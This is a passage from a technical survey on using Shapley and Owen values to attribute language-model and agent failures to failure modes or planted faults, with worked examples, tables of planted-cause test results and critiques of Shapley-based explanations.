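Whether to use the merged value or the sum depends on the purpose. The merged value is more useful to a developer who can only repair a whole category at once. The sum seems better for reporting how much of the failure rate a category accounts for, because it doesn't depend on how the remaining modes are grouped. Jullum and colleagues, however, see no reason to prefer the sum, because it isn't the Shapley value of a game between groups and takes longer to compute.

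The sum doesn't reduce the number of modes to test. But Liu and colleagues note that the same sampled subsets can be used to estimate the total for any group, so an analyst who has sampled 17 modes can try different groupings without running the model again.

Faithfulness also assumes a fixed list of individual members, but failure modes don't come as separate items the way training examples do. "Overlooked constraint" could be one mode, or it could be two, such as overlooked upper limits and overlooked exceptions. Splitting it can change every mode's share, and adding the two parts' shares together won't necessarily restore the original values.

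### One mode under two names

Suppose failure mode A adds 30 points to the failure rate and D adds 20, whatever else is present. A ranks first. Now suppose the list contains A twice, as "ignores discount conditions" and "misses conditional rules". D still adds 20 points to every subset, so it keeps its 20 points, while the two copies of A split 30 points equally by symmetry and get 15 each. D now ranks first, so a developer following the ranking would repair D first, even though repairing A would lower the failure rate more.

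If the modes interact, the duplicate also changes the other mode's share. In the flour problem, the conditional rule R gets 19 points and the unit conversion U gets 9. If R is listed twice and the rule counts as present when either copy is, U comes before both copies in a third of the orders, instead of before R in half of them. U adds 4 points in those orders and 14 in the rest, so its share rises to 10.7. Each copy of R gets 8.7, which is now less than U's share. Adding the copies' shares gives 17.3 points, not R's original 19. *What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the same weights of one-third and two-thirds for a variable when the only other variable has a duplicate.

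In an experiment in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020), duplicating the top-ranked feature three times lowered its rank and moved the third-ranked feature into first place. Lee and colleagues treat duplication and splitting as separate problems, and say that defending against both at once is still an open problem in general.

A language model that merges too few error descriptions leaves duplicates on the list, and one that merges too many combines conditions that need different repairs. Duplicates probably affect the most common modes worst, because a mode behind many wrong answers produces many differently worded descriptions, and two of them are more likely to remain as separate modes. In Yang's method, a duplicate would also take up one of the five places.

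An analyst can look for pairs of modes where adding one changes nothing once the other is present. Two different modes can also show this pattern if either is enough to cause the failure, so the analyst should delete one only if no edit can change one without changing the other.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses a proposal to relax symmetry instead, so that a redundant feature gets no credit if it is a causal descendant of the others. This requires knowing which feature is the cause. Sharma also cites a proof that such asymmetric values can give counter-intuitive results outside a restricted class of models.

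### The Owen value

Merging B and C leaves no separate figure for either. The Owen value, which dates from 1977, divides the failures among the groups first and then within each group. It averages over only the orders in which each group's members appear consecutively, so grouping B and C excludes the orders B, A, C and C, A, B. Averaging over the other four orders gives A 30 points, B 12 and C 8.

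*New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) describes an equivalent procedure in two steps. The analyst first calculates what each part of the group would get if only that part faced the other groups. Against A, B would get 20 points, C would get 16, and both together would get 20. The analyst then treats these three numbers as a new game between B and C, and averages what each adds over the two possible orders. B adds 20 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages 12. C adds 16 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 8.

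For a mode i in a group G of g modes, with m groups in all, Naudot and colleagues give a formula that can be written as

$$\omega_i=\sum_{H}\sum_{L\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|L|!\,(g-|L|-1)!}{g!}\left[v(Q_H\cup L\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup L)\right]$$

H runs over all sets of groups other than G, and Q_H contains every mode in the groups in H. The two fractions are ordinary Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the modes inside G.

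The saving comes from Q_H, because the other groups are always complete or absent. *ShapBPT* (2026), which applies the idea to images, describes the Owen value as an approximation of the Shapley value for this reason. More tests won't bring the Owen value closer to the Shapley value, though, because the two average over different sets of orders.

For twelve modes in three groups of four, the analyst needs only the subsets in which at most one group is incomplete. There are 2³ = 8 subsets in which every group is complete or absent. For the others, choose the incomplete group in 3 ways and some but not all of its modes in 2⁴ − 2 = 14 ways, and make each of the other two groups complete or absent in 2² = 4 ways. That makes 3 × 14 × 4 = 168, and 176 in total, instead of 4,096. In general, m groups of g modes need 2^m + m(2^g − 2)2^(m−1) subsets:

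| Modes | Groups | Subsets for the Owen value | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 groups of 4 | 176 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 4 groups of 5 | 976 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 10 groups of 5 | 154,624 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 50 | 2 halves, each with 5 groups of 5 | 9,724 | about 10¹⁵ |

The last row applies the same rule at two levels, keeping each half together as well as each group. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives 4,096 evaluations for that structure, based on a formula for how the amount of computation grows rather than a count of the subsets.

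Running fewer tests also makes the estimates noisier. With twelve modes, 20 separate problems per subset and failure rates near one half, an Owen value has a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for a Shapley value from the full table. The added noise still seems acceptable, since the full table takes 23 times as many model runs.

The Owen value does not preserve symmetry between modes in different groups. If a model fails only when A, B and C are all present, the three are interchangeable and the Shapley value gives each a third of the rise. If B and C are grouped, the Owen value gives A half and B and C a quarter each. Naudot and colleagues list efficiency and the null player condition among the properties the Owen value keeps. Interchangeable modes within a group still get equal shares, and *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) includes a form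 of symmetry between whole groups among the axioms that define the value.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) states that the Owen values of a group's members add up to the group's Shapley value. Each group's total therefore depends on how the other modes are divided into groups, just as it does when the analyst merges the modes outright.

### When a category can be switched on and off

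All these group values except the sum require switching whole categories on and off without affecting the others. This can go wrong, as it did in Sharma's payment benchmark, whose simulator disturbs messages with six families of faults, including delay, duplication, loss and reordering. Sharma first ran each family alone, listed the individual faults it produced, and pooled the lists. In 199 of 240 episodes, applying the pooled faults to a fault-free schedule did not reproduce the actual schedule. Listing every difference between the actual and fault-free schedules instead reproduced all 240.

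Pooling failed because the families interact. The simulator schedules a duplicate relative to the original message's arrival, which a delay may already have changed. Reordering seemed never to happen when Sharma tested it alone, because messages could change places only after delays had bunched them together. With the other families present, it accounted for a fifth of the moved deliveries.

Sharma concludes that attribution by family is unsound. That is right if the analyst tests families separately and pools the results. But one could presumably run the simulator with each of the 64 combinations of families enabled and divide the loss among the families with the Shapley value. Each family's share would measure the effect of enabling that family, which might help in designing the system. It wouldn't serve Sharma's aim of identifying the message to repair in a particular episode.

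Edits to test problems can interfere with each other in the same way. Suppose one group of modes covers difficult numbers and another covers extra steps. Changing "2 kg bags" to "2,000 g bags" adds a conversion step, but it also adds a large number, so the edit introduces part of the other group as well. The analyst should make all the edits first and then label the modes in the finished text, much as Sharma compared complete schedules.

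A category can be treated as a unit if one problem can contain all its members, if removing them leaves a problem with a known answer, and if adding or removing them doesn't affect another group. Merging can also avoid the need for an impossible combination. In the earlier example, a second discount couldn't occur without the first, but a group containing both discounts needs only problems with both or neither, and it gets all 39 points. Requests for an exact answer and for a rounded answer can't form such a group, because no problem can contain both.

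A category's share has a different meaning if the category counts as present when only one of its members is. In the three-mode example, suppose each problem "with the group" contains either B or C, equally often, but never both. The failure rate with A and the group falls from 60% to 56%, the average of 60% and 52%. A then gets 28 points and the group gets 18, so the total falls from 50 to 46.

A single figure for a category can also hide opposite effects. "Long wording" might include extra rules that raise the failure rate by 20 points and reminders that lower it by 20. If those effects add without interacting, the category's share is zero, and the analyst will discover the harmful rules only by testing them separately.

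## Tests against planted causes, and cheaper methods

Merging failure modes or sampling their orderings reduces the work of attribution but doesn't test whether the resulting shares are right. Yang checked only whether repeated runs found similar modes and ranked them in a similar order, and a method that makes the same mistake every time can pass that check.

A stronger test uses a failure whose cause the researcher has planted. For failure modes, a researcher could instruct a model to ignore discount rules, run the whole procedure on it, and see whether ignored discounts get the largest share. Nobody seems to have tried this. The closest tests concern the steps of an agent and the faults in a payment system.

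### Two steps that fail together

In *Causal Agent Replay* (June 2026), the players are the steps of an agent's run. The value v(S) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their original actions and the agent chooses its actions again at the other steps.

The planted test is a simulation with three steps, in which the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The paper gives the total to be shared as 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies that a fresh decision at either step goes wrong with probability q = 0.3. The probability of failure is 0.09 with neither step held at its wrong decision, 0.3 with one held and 1 with both. Each step therefore adds 0.21 if it is held first and 0.7 if it is held second, so its exact share is the average, 0.455.

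The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the true shares. Their sum of 0.909 was also close to the true total of 0.91, but this is weaker evidence, because shares estimated from sampled orders add up to the total even when the individual shares are wrong.

The single-step effects in the same test were too large because when the agent decides one step again, it also decides all later steps again. Redoing the earlier of the two steps lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91, and redoing the later one lowers it from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.61, but the total reduction to be explained is only 0.91.

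This small test used three simulated steps and no language model. It shows that the estimator can divide a joint failure correctly when the list of players is complete.

### Faults planted in a payment system

Sharma ran a much larger test. Each planted episode with a fault starts from a payment case that the agent handles without loss. Sharma injects chosen faults, such as a dropped message, and checks that the agent now loses money. The agents are three fixed decision procedures, not language models, so every replay is exact. The 545 episodes fall into four groups:

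- **Single (169 episodes):** one fault causes the loss.
- **Conjunctive (126):** two faults cause the loss together and neither does any harm alone, so repairing either one is enough.
- **Overdetermined (70):** either of two faults is enough to cause the loss, so both need repair.
- **Agent (180):** the faults do no harm, and the agent loses money through its own decisions.

Every episode also contains decoys, which are faults that do no harm even alongside the real causes. An earlier version of the test had none, so a rule that blamed the earliest faulty message scored 100% because there were no harmless faults to blame by mistake. A planted test for failure modes would need harmless modes on its list for the same reason.

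The table shows how often each method's top-ranked cause was a true one, in percent:

| Method | Single | Conjunctive | Overdetermined | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the agent's last irreversible step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 7 | 13 | 53 | 0 |
| Change only the agent's steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Repair one fault at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
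| Rank agent steps and single repairs together | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Find the smallest sufficient set of repairs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Repairing one fault at a time fails on overdetermined losses because the other fault still causes the whole loss, so each repair scores zero.

A method that changes only the agent's steps can never identify a fault, because faults aren't among its candidate causes. The baseline that did this attributed $114,383.40 of losses to the agent that the faults had caused. Sharma stresses that this baseline is stripped down and that its result isn't a score for *Causal Agent Replay*. The same error occurs when a failure mode is missing from the list and its failures are attributed to other modes.

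The perfect score for Shapley values measures whether the top-ranked cause was a true one, not whether the shares had the right size. The test also used exact replay, which removes the measurement noise that affects failure rates. An earlier version of the method got every overdetermined episode wrong because it ranked the faults' Shapley values against scores for the agent's steps. A step that could have avoided the whole loss outranked two faults that shared it. Analysts of failure modes shouldn't rank one mode's Shapley value against another's remove-one score either.

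### How often the effects fail to add up

Sharma also analysed 320 episodes in which unplanted faults caused losses. In 27.8% of them (95% confidence interval 23.3% to 32.3%), the effects of individual repairs did not add up to the total loss. In 5.6%, every individual repair scored zero even though the faults had changed the result. These rates depend on how the simulator generates faults, so they are weak evidence of how often failure modes interact.

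Sampling orders gave nearly the same shares as the full calculation. The absolute differences between the two sets added up to at most 1.88%.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with 20 players, about as many as the longer lists of failure modes would have. The players are the actions of four language-model agents over five time steps in simulated economies and markets. The paper compares exact Shapley values with sampled ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shares have the same proportions. With a sample size of 10, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model and the simulation. With 1,000, it was at least 0.99 in every case. This is encouraging for 20 failure modes, but the agents' actions were either replayed or replaced with safe ones, so the comparison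 doesn't test how well sampling works when a model's answers vary.

### The smallest set of repairs

Sharma compared the methods by what happens when an operator repairs the faults they identify:

| Method | Loss removed | Episodes fully fixed | Replays per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one fault at a time | 82.4% | 81.1% | 8.4 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley values | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

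Repairing one fault at a time takes about one replay per fault. Shapley values need a replay for every combination of faults, or about 194 replays at the average of 7.6 faults per episode. The average number of replays across episodes is higher than that, because the count doubles with each added fault.

The method that needs the least computation of the three looks for a minimal sufficient set, the smallest set of faults that, when repaired together, removes the loss. The search tries single faults, then pairs, then triples, and stops as soon as a repair works. Sharma capped the search at three faults, but none of the 320 episodes needed more than two.

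An average of 2.3 replays is surprisingly low, since finding a single cause among seven faults by trying them in random order takes four replays on average. Repairing any one of several faults may often have been enough, or the search may have tried likely candidates first. Sharma doesn't describe the order. In a hard case with 17 failure modes, the search may have to test 833 sets of up to three modes, which is still far fewer than the 131,072 possible sets.

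A minimal set shows what to repair, but not how much of the loss each fault accounts for. In one of Sharma's examples, a merchant lost $28 on a $24.99 order. Only two of the seven faults mattered, a dropped settlement message and a reordering in the bank feed. Neither caused the loss alone, so repairing either would have prevented it. The Shapley value assigns $14 of the loss to each. The search stops at whichever of the two it tries first, so the other is missing from the result even though it was just as necessary.

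The minimal set shows how many repairs the operator has to make, which two equal Shapley values do not. If both faults were necessary for the loss, the set contains one of them. If either alone was sufficient, it contains both, and an operator who repaired only the top-ranked fault by Shapley value would gain nothing.

For failure modes, the analyst would start with all the modes present and look for the smallest set whose removal brings the failure rate down to a target. In the three-mode example, removing A lowers the rate from 60% to 20%, while removing B or C alone leaves it above 50%. If the target is 20%, removing A is enough, and the search takes at most three tests after measuring the full set. If the target is 10%, the analyst has to remove all three modes. The analyst has to choose this target, whereas Sharma could use the loss in a world without faults.

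Noise can also make the search reject a set that meets the target. Suppose the target is a 20% failure rate, removing A gives a true rate of exactly 20%, and the analyst tests 20 problems. The measured rate will exceed 20% about 37% of the time, and the search will then reject A and go on to larger sets. The analyst could allow a margin above the target, or retest the most promising sets on more problems.

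A developer deciding what to repair should therefore probably begin with single removals, which require evaluating K + 1 subsets, including the full set. If no single removal helps much, the developer can try pairs. A full Shapley calculation is worthwhile when someone needs to divide the whole failure rate among the modes, for example to compare each mode's contribution in two models.

### Checks when the cause isn't known

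With real failures, a researcher can still test an attribution by acting on it and measuring the effect. Tang and colleagues deleted the 3 or 10 actions with the highest Shapley values from a simulation and measured how far the risk of an extreme event fell. Across three simulations and five language models, deleting the actions selected by Shapley value reduced the risk most in 24 of 30 comparisons with four other methods.

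In one simulated economy with agents based on GPT-4o mini, deleting the top three actions lowered the risk by 36%, while deleting three at random raised it by 3.5%. But with Qwen-Plus, deleting the top three raised the risk by 32%. This can happen because the test deletes actions only from the complete run, whereas a Shapley value averages an action's effect over many combinations of actions. The comparison also left out an obvious method that needs less computation, ranking the actions by the effect of deleting each one alone.

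Another option is to compare attributions with human judgements. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, used a benchmark of 184 failures in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their method combines Shapley values with several other components. On the subset with short runs, it found the right step in 36.2% of cases, compared with 24.5% without the Shapley component.

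Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of the benchmark, about 18 failures, for testing. If they measured accuracy on that part, the drop of 11.7 points amounts to about two failures at most. Human labels are also weaker evidence than planted causes, because the annotators may be wrong and a label that names one decisive step can't represent a joint cause.

Ma and colleagues also used their diagnoses to repair 50 failed runs. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random repairs. This is better evidence that the diagnoses are useful, though it tests the whole method rather than the Shapley values alone.

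### Whether the shares measure importance

The most thorough critique is *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues. It is about the input features of predictive models, and some of its arguments apply to failure modes more than others do.

One objection is that a large share doesn't show what to change. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², with x = 1. The feature x gets a positive share, but raising x would lower the score. A failure mode is either present or absent, so the analyst at least knows which way to change it, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain, as the overdetermined losses show. The objection applies fully to anyone who reads φ as the gain from a repair. The remedy is to report the remove-one score beside φ.

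Kumar and colleagues also argue that people prefer explanations that name a necessary cause. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at a certain temperature, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. In a beetle with both mutations, the temperature was necessary but neither mutation was. They consider it a mistake to split the outcome among all three. The Shapley value does split it, but it gives two-thirds to the temperature and a sixth to each mutation, so the necessary cause still ranks first. If the causes were failure modes, this ranking would be useful, but a developer might wrongly expect repairing one of the lesser modes to remove a sixth of the failures.

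Their objection to equal shares seems less serious for failure modes. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same share, however large its value. The comparable case is a model that fails only when every failure mode is present, where equal shares seem right because the modes are equally necessary. Ordinary multiplicative effects don't produce equal shares. If mode A spoils half of the answers that would otherwise be right and mode B spoils a fifth, A gets 45 points and B gets 15.

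Kumar and colleagues also quote game theorists who doubt the additivity axiom because the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. The sum does have a clear meaning for failure modes, because adding two games means pooling the failures from two sets of test problems.

Their warning about unrealistic inputs is harder to answer. Shapley methods often test a predictive model on combinations of features that never occur, so the result depends partly on how the model behaves on data unlike its training data. An edited problem is at least a real question with a correct answer. But the objection gets stronger as K grows and the edited problems become more crowded, and better sampling doesn't weaken it.

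### Irrelevant features with positive shares

A series of papers makes a broader claim. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can get a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Here, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one rule that explains the prediction without superfluous conditions.

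These results depend partly on how v is defined. Methods for explaining predictions usually set v(S) to the model's average output when only the features in S are known, and a feature can change that average without being part of any such rule. With failure modes, v(S) is a measured failure rate. If the model always fails or always succeeds on each combination of modes, and adding a mode never turns failure into success, a mode gets a positive share exactly when it belongs to some minimal combination that causes failure.

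The protection disappears if a mode sometimes prevents failures. Suppose a mode adds 10 points to the failure rate when it occurs alone and removes 10 when the only other mode is present. Its share is zero, even though it matters in both cases. Sharma's simulator had helpful faults. One agent shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and missing messages sometimes kept it from shipping when it should have waited. On balance, the faults reduced its losses. An analyst should therefore check the separate contributions before dismissing a mode with a share near zero.

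*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces part of the problem to sets of features that the calculation should leave out. The same applies to sets of failure modes that can't occur together.

### When one term does as well

Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, ask whether the full Shapley sum is worth computing. They want to find which sensor in a system an attacker has tampered with. Their v(S) is the negative logarithm of the joint probability density, assuming no attack, of the readings from the sensors in S, so less likely readings give a higher value.

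If the sensors are independent, the joint density is a product and its logarithm is a sum. Adding sensor i then changes v by the same amount for every S, so its Shapley value equals v(i), the score of that sensor alone. A test based on v(i) therefore makes exactly the same errors as one based on the Shapley value, and a simulation with 20 million readings confirmed this. The proof works for any additive v, so add-one scores are enough for failure modes when their effects add up, as already described.

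With dependent sensors, the Shapley value did badly. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and tampered only with the second. As they increased the tampering, the probability that the Shapley test blamed the untouched sensor approached 1. The formula for two sensors explains why:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,v(1)+\tfrac12\left[v(1,2)-v(2)\right]$$

The term in brackets measures how improbable the first reading is given the second. If tampering raises the second reading to 20, the first should be about 16, so a normal reading near 0 looks extremely improbable. The single term v(1) ignores the second sensor, so it avoids mistaking that normal reading for an anomaly.

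This difficulty mostly doesn't carry over to edited problems, because the analyst decides which modes each one contains. It therefore doesn't matter that long problems usually have more conditions. If a mode gets a share because it makes another mode worse, it does contribute to those failures. The warning applies more to analysts who label modes in ordinary problems, where a harmless mode can be assigned some of the blame for a harmful one that usually accompanies it. Blum and colleagues also ask a different question, which sensor to blame, and a good answer to it need not divide the blame.

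### Favouring some orders over others

Asymmetric Shapley values give some orders more weight than others. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) defines them with any non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the ordinary Shapley value weights all orders equally. An analyst who believes that long wording causes overlooked constraints might count only the orders in which long wording comes first, to give the root cause more of the credit.

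Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show that this can do the opposite. When two causes are redundant, the first gets all the credit, as intended, but when they work only in combination, the second gets it all. In one of their examples, the outcome is the product of two independent variables that each average zero. Neither predicts the outcome alone, so the later variable gets full credit, although both contribute equally.

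Similar interactions appear in real data on violent crime in American communities. The proportion of residents aged 12 to 29 explained 7.6% of the variation in crime rates, and the proportion of men who had never married explained 9.2%. Together they explained 22.7%, more than the sum of the two figures, although they are closely correlated and would be expected to explain less. Most of the extra would go to whichever was added second.

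Kelen and colleagues recommend using asymmetric values with additive models, which rule out most such interactions. That doesn't suit failure modes, because interactions are the main reason for using the Shapley value. Their criticism doesn't apply to the ordinary Shapley value, but it matters when only one order is possible, as with a second discount that can't occur without the first. The second discount then gets all the joint effect, so the analyst should report that effect separately and not treat it as evidence that the second discount is worse.
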